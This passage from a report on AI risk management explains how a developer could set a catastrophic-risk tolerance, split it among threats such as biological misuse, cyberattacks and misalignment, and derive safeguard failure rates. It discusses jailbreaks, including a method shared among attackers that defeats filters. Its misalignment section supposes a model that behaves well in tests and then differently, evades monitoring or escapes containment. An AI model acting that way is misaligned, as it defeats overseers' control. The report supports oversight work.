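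In aviation, the clearest failure came from an assumption about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, a manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly if they should recognise the warning and the response is not too demanding. On the 737 MAX, a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem, so it rated the malfunction below catastrophic, and the strictest requirements did not apply. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

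### What an AI developer could use

An AI developer could set surrogate targets now, such as requiring that expert testers fail to get usable weapon instructions from a model in 200 hours of trying. It would still need an argument linking that result to the risk of catastrophe, like the one NRC staff made to link large releases to deaths.

Dividing up a risk budget doesn't require failure data either. The Concorde authorities divided their total equally without counting the failure conditions, and an AI developer could also start with equal shares. It should then count its threats, because convenient assumptions can easily persist, as the aviation figure has for 60 years.

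The NRC's rules for changes may be the easiest part to copy. AI developers often alter a model after approving it, by giving it new tools, letting it work alone for longer or relaxing a filter. Staff could approve changes that add very little risk, refer larger ones to whoever approved the release, and keep a running total so that many small changes don't add up to a large one. At first, they could describe the added risk in words rather than numbers.

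The FAA also has a method for systems too complex to test exhaustively, including software. The manufacturer has to define what the system must do, check that those requirements are complete, and verify that the design meets them. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more dangerous. An AI developer could apply this method to its monitoring software, but applying it to the model itself would be much harder because the developer trains the model's behaviour instead of specifying it line by line.

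AI developers cannot yet estimate failure rates the way Ma did. Ma could use records of thousands of generator starts every year since 1998, on machines that changed slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on an older system's service record only if they show that the new system is similar in relevant ways, and nobody has a reliable way to show this for two AI models.

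The nuclear figures also don't account for an intelligent opponent. The NRC's safety goals exclude security against theft and sabotage, which it regulates separately. If an AI developer had two filters that each missed 1 harmful request in 100, and their misses were independent, 1 in 10,000 would get past both. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and could do better by working out what kind of request both filters miss. Once that attacker shares the method, the failure rate the developer measured before release no longer applies.

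## Stating the appetite: zero tolerance, words or numbers

Nuclear and aviation authorities could derive equipment targets because they had first decided how much risk was too much. An AI developer's board can state its limit on catastrophic risk by refusing to accept any, describing the acceptable level in words, or giving a number.

### Accepting no risk

Under zero tolerance, no benefit can justify a risk of catastrophe. The case for it is mainly moral. A company that weighs deaths against revenue will sometimes find that the revenue outweighs the deaths, and the people who die may have had no share in it. A limit of zero is also hard to reinterpret, because a manager who wants to release a model can argue that its risk is "low" but not that it is zero. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, accepts part of this reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting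 People* (2001), which argues that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

Taken literally, zero tolerance forbids any activity whose risk nobody can rule out. For example, trustees who accept no chance of a drowning in their pool have to drain it. A developer can't prove that capable models will never contribute to a catastrophe, so it would have to stop building them.

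Some people want development to stop. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that if anyone creates artificial superintelligence at the field's current level of understanding, the most likely result is disaster. The paper appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but presents the three writers' own views. For anyone who shares those views, forbidding the work is the right answer, but that doesn't help staff decide which models are safe enough. If a board announces zero tolerance and the company keeps training, staff can only guess how much risk the board will accept.

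Zero tolerance works better when it bans something that people can observe. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is absolute, and engineers can obey it because it concerns the aircraft's design. The pool's trustees can likewise ban swimming without a lifeguard. A developer could commit to never publishing the weights of a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Each ban closes one route to catastrophe, but the board still has to say how much risk it accepts from other routes.

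### An upper limit and a duty to go lower

Some British safety law sounds like zero tolerance, but the regulator, HSE, has read it as allowing some risk. The COMAH regulations on major chemical hazards require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interpreted this as a duty to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. Under this duty, the operator has to ask what more it could do, and do it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

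ALARP alone sets no maximum level of risk, because a very dangerous activity may already be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it. HSE therefore adds an upper limit, and a lower limit below which it usually requires no further reduction.

| Yearly chance that a given person dies | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
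| Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming and forestry, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999–2000, far fewer than the limit would allow. In practice, safety depends mostly on the duty to keep reducing the risk. HSE first published the framework in 1988 and still relies on it.

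The withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, a 2008 figure. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the benefit's value when the risk is close to the upper limit. Suppose an AI developer faces a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its model helps to kill 10,000 people, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. On average the safeguard would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, worth £82,500. With the factor of ten, the developer would have to adopt it at any cost up to £825,000 a year. If the event would kill 10 million people, that limit rises to £825 million a year.

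This approach keeps up the pressure to reduce risk without demanding the impossible, but it would be hard to apply to AI. HSE expected operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates showed, and AI developers have much less of it to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to price. A board can also derive a capability threshold only from the upper limit, not from the duty to keep reducing risk, so it still has to state that limit in words or as a number.

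### Words such as "low"

A board that writes "low" avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why the systems fail, and there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or what protection the model will then need. A verbal standard lets specialists use new evidence as it arrives without the board having to rewrite its policy each time.

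People attach very different probabilities to the same words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a 1951 intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

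In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how readers interpret the panel's probability phrases. The panel defines each phrase numerically, such as a chance below 10% for "very unlikely". Readers generally took the phrases to be less extreme than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the definitions.

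Neither work concerned AI, where the disagreement could be even wider. In ordinary speech, a 1% chance and a 1 in a million chance are both "low". Two executives could therefore sign the same policy while one believes it permits 10,000 times as much risk as the other does. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its own recommendations, which ask developers for strong arguments that their models are safe. It says developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

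A risk appetite stated in words is also hard to divide among threats. If a developer faces five threats and staff judge each one "low", the total risk may not be low. A board that would call anything up to 5% low could end up accepting a total risk of 25%.

Regulators deal with vague risk terms by defining them. The FAA's rule uses the term "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as one in a billion per flight hour. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but it has still not attached a level of risk to the phrase.

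A board can also define its risk appetite by comparison with another risk, but it should check how many deaths that would permit. Suppose the directors say that their models must add no more to the average person's risk of death than the gas supply does in Britain. By HSE's figures, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s. Across 8 billion people, a limit at that level would allow an average of about 5,300 deaths a year, even though it sounds very strict.

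### Numbers

Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They want the increase stated in absolute terms because relative increases can mislead. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

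Some of the reasons for stating the appetite as a number are practical. Staff can check whether a risk estimate exceeds the number, and can divide it among threats. If they measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they can see whether the company is accepting much more risk from one than the other. A number also leaves engineers free to replace an old safeguard with a better one.

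Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a number for acceptable risk before building a model helps keep a company honest. Once the model exists, the company has strong reasons to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

The main objection to a numerical limit is false precision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of a catastrophe somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the board's limit is 1 in 10,000. The estimate then can't show whether the model is within the limit. The board could require the top of the range to be below the limit,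 which would create a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the point where staff must act and the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. But with a range this wide, almost every powerful model might fail.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform but not determine decisions. A developer would use its accepted level of risk to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those, because it can test a model's abilities more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a disaster. It could also compare risk estimates directly with the accepted level, as one consideration among several.

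If a limit only informs a decision, exceeding it can simply prompt a conversation, which is what Jamie Dimon wanted after a breach at JPMorgan. Koessler and colleagues suggest a partial solution: attach a compulsory step to the number. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. Staff could not ignore the estimate, but it would not decide the release on its own, since it is uncertain.

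A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a threat into steps and asking different people about each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone think of a weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the ingredients, and so on through to release. No single assessor could then easily steer the result. But if five assessors felt the same pressure and each halved an honest probability, the product of their answers would be 32 times too low. The assessors therefore need to be independent of the company as well as of one another.

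Collman and colleagues object to leaving numbers out altogether. They reviewed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included a plan to quantify its estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the policies they reviewed, but the new versions don't state an acceptable level either.

Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, as long as it covered unidentified threats and the company updated it. Developers might object that critics would attack any number they published. Collman and colleagues want numbers published largely to allow such criticism, because outsiders can't check reasoning they can't see. They also note that NASA frequently publishes both its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

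Uncertainty about a model's risk shouldn't stop a board from saying how much risk it would accept, even if it is a good reason to distrust any estimate. A passenger can decide to refuse any flight with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, even without knowing the chance for a particular plane. Similarly, a board can choose an acceptable level of risk before anyone knows how to measure it. Staff would then have to argue that a model falls within that level, or admit that they can't.

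Later proposals give more guidance on how to choose the number than on what it should be. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. Raman and colleagues recommend safety margins and tell developers to match the likelihood of each intolerable outcome to its severity, but do not give definitive likelihoods. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) said it remained unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate.

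### How bad a catastrophe has to be

A limit of 1 in 10,000 means little until the board specifies the event it applies to. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic define such events in three quite different ways.

| Document | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
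| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems |

An attack that killed 500 people would meet the first definition but probably not the other two. OpenAI wrote the first definition for legal compliance and says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic does not attach a figure to its phrase and handles statutory definitions in separate documents. It is more concrete about new biological and chemical weapons, where its threshold concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19.

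OpenAI reasonably set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. But a limit on the worst disasters does not cover smaller ones, which may be much more likely. A board can solve this by setting a different acceptable probability for each level of harm.

HSE starts from an accident at a major industrial site that kills at least 50 people, and considers it intolerable if the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Its withdrawn guidance extended this to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear regulator, whose rule Koessler and colleagues report, requires it to be a hundred times rarer. If *D* is the number of deaths, the highest tolerable yearly chances are:

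British line: 0.01 ÷ *D*

Dutch line: 0.001 ÷ *D*²

For 1,000 deaths, the British line gives 1 in 100,000 and the Dutch line 1 in a billion. Part of the gap comes from the Dutch regulator's stronger aversion to large accidents. Under the British line, expected deaths are the same at every level of harm, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people counts as equally bad as a 1 in a million chance of killing a million. A board that considers the second risk worse needs a steeper line, like the Dutch one.

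Neither line works for human extinction. For 8 billion deaths, even the British line would allow a yearly chance of only about 1 in 800 billion. No developer could show that its models met that limit, so the rule would amount to zero tolerance. HSE intended its figure only for major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other hazards.

HSE's limit for individuals gives a more usable figure. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so HSE's limit for the public would cap that chance at 1 in 10,000 a year. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director, put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year. At that level, the risk would reach the limit if one in 400 such losses of control killed everyone.

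The board must also say when and where harm counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but a terrorist may need several years to turn a model's advice into a weapon. A developer could account for this delay by counting the harm in the year the model gave the advice. It would have to count harm anywhere in the world, because its customers and their targets may be in any country. It would also have to decide whether to count indirect effects, and whether the limit covers the total risk or only the risk its own model adds.

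### Who is entitled to set the level

Shareholders choose to invest and can sell, but nobody has given a developer's directors authority over the lives of people outside the company. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and that they have better incentives than companies to choose levels that are good for society.

Britain faced this question over nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, Layfield thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and people had too little information to understand how the regulator reached its decisions. Publishing the figures would let the public, experts and Parliament respond.

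HSE's figure for accidents that kill at least 50 people also has a political origin. It comes from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a major accident could have killed many residents. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and after improvements at the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its figure on that judgement. Residents who disagreed with the judgement could vote against the government.

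Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether the developers' arguments are adequate. Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and other affected groups to set thresholds together.

Regulation also has difficulties. Companies know more about their models, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in national defences, so neither has all the information. A catastrophe could also kill people in countries whose governments had no say. Even experienced regulators disagree widely about acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

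Meeting a numerical limit doesn't settle every objection either. The average risk from gas in Britain was below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, but people were angry that some landlords endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks, and HSE took firm enforcement action. People may likewise object to a small AI risk if a company could have removed it cheaply and chose not to.

Until a regulator sets a level, developers set one themselves, because every release accepts some risk whether or not anyone writes it down. A board can at least publish its level before a particular release depends on it, so outsiders can object in time. It also has a reason to set a stricter level than it would for volunteers, because the risk is imposed on the public. HSE's upper limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

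## Dividing the accepted risk among threats and working back to a safeguard requirement

Once a board has set an upper limit on catastrophic risk, staff have to divide it among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Engineers can then work out how often a safeguard may fail. In an example with invented numbers, a developer's board accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that the company's models cause an event that kills at least 10,000 people.

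### How separate risks combine

If several threats are independent, the chance that none of them happens is the product of the chances that each one doesn't. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

*P* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of the separate threats. For two threats of 1 in 1,000 each, the formula gives 0.001999, while simple addition gives 0.002. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the case where both happen. The gap grows with the probabilities, so five threats of 5% each add up to 25%, but the exact figure is 22.6%. When the risks are small, staff can simply add them.

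Small risks also build up over time and across companies. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a catastrophe every year for ten years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that decade is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, even though each board could call its own yearly risk low. A government that accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from the whole industry would have to hold each of the five to 1 in 5,000, and lower that limit when a sixth company joined them.

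Inside a company, too, a yearly limit covers every model in use, so an old model that customers still rely on keeps using up part of it after its successor comes out.

### A budget for one developer

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, compare a risk tolerance to a budget. A developer may "spend" risk up to the total, and it divides the total among capabilities and the scenarios that go with them. The invented developer divides its 1 in 1,000 like this:

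| Threat | Share of the budget | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 40% | 4 in 10,000 |
| Misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) | 30% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Cyberattack | 20% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Threats nobody has identified | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

The company has to choose these percentages, because the mathematics does not determine them. Campos and colleagues suggest that experts advise on the choice, taking into account the expected benefits of each capability and the company's priorities. A company that wants its models to excel at coding might allot more of the accepted risk to cyber misuse. If it can cut cyber risk cheaply but can hardly cut biological risk at all, it makes sense to give biology the larger share. Staff can also move unused risk from one threat to another, as a bank does between trading desks, because every share refers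 to the same event, at least 10,000 deaths.

For biological misuse, the share is 0.0004 a year. To turn it into a safeguard requirement, staff need two more numbers, also invented here. They expect 20 serious attempts a year by people who would use the model, and they think its full help would add 0.005 to each attempt's chance of success. Let *s* be the fraction of attempts in which the safeguards fail and the attacker gets that help.

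20 × 0.005 × *s* ≤ 0.0004

*s* ≤ 0.004

With no safeguards, the model would add about 0.1 successful attacks a year. The safeguards may therefore fail in at most 0.4% of attempts, or 1 in 250.

The figure of 0.005 measures marginal risk, which is the risk this developer's model adds to that already posed by other models and tools. It therefore excludes attackers who would have succeeded without the model. If a rival released an equally helpful model with no safeguards, the marginal risk would fall, although the public would be in more danger.

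An attempt here means a whole campaign, which could involve thousands of requests to the model. Suppose an attacker can try 100 independent ways of getting past the safeguards and needs only one to work. To keep the campaign's chance of success to 0.4%, each way must have at most about a 1 in 25,000 chance of working. A filter that stops 99.6% of harmful requests falls far short of this requirement, because its 0.4% failure rate applies to each request rather than to the whole campaign.

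The inequality also gives a capability threshold above which a model needs safeguards. Without safeguards, *s* is 1, and the developer stays within its share only if the model adds no more than 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, to an attempt's chance of success. Nobody can measure such a small addition directly, so specialists would have to choose a task on which the model's performance indicates it.

### How much depends on one guess

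The 0.005 is the least certain number in the calculation. If it is ten times too high or too low, the requirement is off by the same factor.

| Added chance of success per attempt | Added attacks per year without safeguards | Highest failure rate for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.04% |

The developer's safeguards might already be good enough if the maximum allowed failure rate is 4%, but a limit of 0.04% might force it to keep the model off the market. Even showing that a failure rate is that low would take a very large number of tests.

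Using the middle row as a compromise would permit almost four times as much risk as intended if staff think the three values are equally likely. The average is then 0.0185, and 90% of it comes from the worst case. To keep the average risk within the share, the safeguards may fail in only about 0.1% of attempts.

An effective model may also increase the number of attempts by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts doubled to 40, the highest acceptable failure rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%.

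### Pairing a capability with a control

Staff cannot observe an added chance of success, so Campos and colleagues propose two kinds of measurable signal. A key risk indicator stands in for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator stands in for how well the protection works, such as the number of jailbreaks per month. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.)

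The indicators' thresholds come in if-then pairs. According to Campos and colleagues, setting any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. The same holds in the invented example, where 20 attempts a year and a share of 0.0004 mean that the added chance of success multiplied by the safeguards' failure rate cannot exceed 0.00002. A model that doubles the added chance of success therefore needs safeguards that fail half as often.

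Their fictional example concerns Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must reach level 3 on a scale of security against theft of the model's weights, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. This rule would be incomplete on its own, because security against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the model with a jailbreak. The developer would need a second control threshold for misuse by customers.

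Campos and colleagues suggest choosing a test by asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Those tasks then become the test. With an ordinary benchmark, researchers write the questions first, and someone later has to guess what a score of 60% implies about real-world risk.

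A developer that cannot reach the required control threshold must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues expect this to matter in practice because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer may be unable to improve *s* much and have to limit what its models can do instead. They want developers to set the thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise.

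They also concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The link between threshold and tolerance depends on a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm, with an estimate for each step.

### Safeguards that slow attackers down

The fraction *s* treats each safeguard as a door that either opens or stays shut. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a more realistic model in which safeguards cost attackers time. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) Their formula for the yearly risk from novice attackers is:

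Risk = *a* × *D* × *p*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and *p* is the average chance of success, given how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this risk with and without its AI assistant and compares the difference with a threshold.

Safeguards change *p* by using up an attacker's time. If an attacker will spend 20 weeks on a plot and needs eight of them to get past the safeguards, their chance of success is the same as that of someone who spends 12 weeks with an unprotected model. If the lost time cuts the added chance of success from 0.005 to 0.001, the safeguards have removed 80% of the added risk. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to an *s* of 20%, which is 50 times the invented developer's limit.

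This version is more useful because engineers can measure how long it takes testers to get past a safeguard. To simplify the calculation, Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that each attempt is independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. However, overly cautious assumptions can lead to repeated false alarms, which will burden the company and may lead staff to ignore the model.

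### Asking experts about cyberattacks

SaferAI, the organisation where Campos and most of his co-authors worked, has tried to build risk models with real estimates. It began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), then published a fuller method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts using it choose a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the harm it would cause without AI. They then pick tests that indicate how much a model could help, ask experts what each result implies for each step, and combine the answers.

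*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Because an attempt succeeds only if every step does, the paper estimates the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one, which avoids treating the steps as independent.

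Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which criminals break into a small company, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. For a model able to complete a given hacking task, each expert estimated quantities such as how many criminals would attack and how often they would succeed. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their disagreements online and answered again.

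This took a lot of work, because each expert gave up to 50 sets of estimates in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together to produce a range for the total risk.

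The human and simulated experts both estimated the ransom scenario. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% or less on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times as high. For a developer working back to a safeguard requirement, that is the difference between adjacent rows of the table above.

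The humans also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities and about models more capable than any they had seen. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. A few very high values pulled the average of the human estimates so far above the median that it fell outside the middle half of the estimates. A developer that used the median would make the same mistake as staff who choose the middle row.

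In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the estimated risk. In the other two it appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than they started with. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They see more value in comparisons, such as which step of an attack benefits most from AI, and in publishing numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

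A developer would have to add two things to these models before using them for a risk budget. The first is the chance of one enormous attack. The models estimate average damage in dollars per year, which is little help in working out that chance, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate. The second is *s*, the chance that an attacker gets access to the AI. The models in effect set *s* at 1 by assuming unrestricted access, because determined people could still get past the safeguards of the time. Murray and colleagues say that a later version could multiply the result by the chance of access.

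The estimates are also becoming outdated. Their "state of the art" dates from October 2025, and the highest Cybench score they include is 55%. Less than a year later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Asking experts about biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. It multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try, and how likely an attempt is to start an epidemic. The resulting chance is 0.15% without further help from AI. It rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI could substantially help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody added safeguards. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting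 tournaments, reviewed the work and gave a median of 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%.

The safeguard requirement varies widely across the range of expert estimates. The invented developer's share for biological misuse is 0.04% a year. On Righetti's central estimates, AI adds 0.85 percentage points of risk, so safeguards could let through about 5% of the added risk. If the true risk with AI were 13%, almost all of it added by AI, they could let through only about 0.3%. If it were 0.15%, they could let through at least 27%. The invented example, with an unprotected risk of about 10% a year, is near the pessimistic end. A developer could defend any of these requirements by citing the same study, so the board needs to decide in advance how cautious an estimate staff must use.

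For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey isn't fully independent evidence, since Righetti worked on both studies and used it in his model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

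The survey also asked about safeguards. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median expert's estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.1 percentage points of added risk that remain are still two and a half times the invented developer's biological share, although they cover every company's models. A single developer also can't make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

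Better evidence can narrow the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw the results of a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, and the range of their forecasts narrowed notably. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found AI made people five times as successful, the risk of an outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, so staff can't enter a trial result directly into the formula as the added chance of success.

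### When attackers share a method

Limiting each threat to its share keeps the total risk within the accepted level only if each estimate accounts for connections between threats and between attackers. Jailbreaks make this difficult because an attacker who finds one can publish it for others to use.

Suppose the invented developer's safeguards normally fail in 0.2% of attempts, half the permitted 0.4%. There is also a 2% chance each year that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone. If such a jailbreak would keep working for a year, the average failure rate, allowing for the chance that none is published, would be about 2.2%, more than five times the limit. If the developer would block it within a month, the average would stay just under 0.4%. A safeguard that passes every test before release can therefore still exceed the permitted failure rate if the developer is slow to repair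 it.

The same jailbreak might also help people plan cyberattacks. Staff who had estimated the two threats separately would need to raise both estimates and check how many of their safeguards depend on the same filter or team.

### The share for unknown threats

Unlike the other shares, the 10% reserve covers risk that nobody can estimate. Murray and colleagues say entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach from theirs. The board chose 1 in 10,000 as an allowance, and the true risk could be far higher.

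The reserve is still useful for bookkeeping. Campos and colleagues want testers to search for dangers without a fixed list, and give the example of models that can take in very long documents. Such a model might help with a biological weapon by using papers that a user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. When testers find a new threat like this, staff can give it a share from the reserve. If the reserve is too small, they have to cut another threat's share or ask the board to accept more risk. Without a reserve, every discovery would put the company over its limit, so staff would have a reason not to look for new threats.

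### Misalignment has no attempts to count

The formula for biological misuse works because attackers are separate people, and staff can at least guess how many there are. A misaligned model has no comparable number of attempts. All its copies have the same weights, so if one copy would act against the developer in some situation, thousands might do so at once. For the same reason, thousands of copies behaving well do not count as thousands of independent tests.

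Staff could instead split the risk into *q*, the chance that the model has goals that would lead it to cause a catastrophe if it could, and *c*, the chance that a model with such goals would succeed despite the developer's controls.

*q* × *c* ≤ 0.0003

If *q* were 3%, *c* could be no more than 1%. But *q* is hard to estimate, because it describes a single model that either has such goals or doesn't, and a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. *c* may be easier to estimate, because developers can test whether the model can evade monitoring or escape from a restricted computer system, but the results will change as models become more capable. Murray and colleagues mean their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

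Estimates by informed people can also far exceed the budget. Christiano put the chance of losing control of AI within a year at 4%. His estimate covers the whole industry, but if only one in 100 such losses killed 10,000 people, the risk would be 0.04% a year, which is more than the invented developer's entire share for misalignment.

A developer in this position can keep the 0.03% as the standard its argument about misalignment has to meet, and state that argument in words. If the argument isn't strong enough, staff can restrict what the model can do or ask the board for a larger share. They should not record the risk as zero just because they have no number for it, since that would let them allocate the misalignment share to other threats.

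## The risk tolerance implied by capability thresholds

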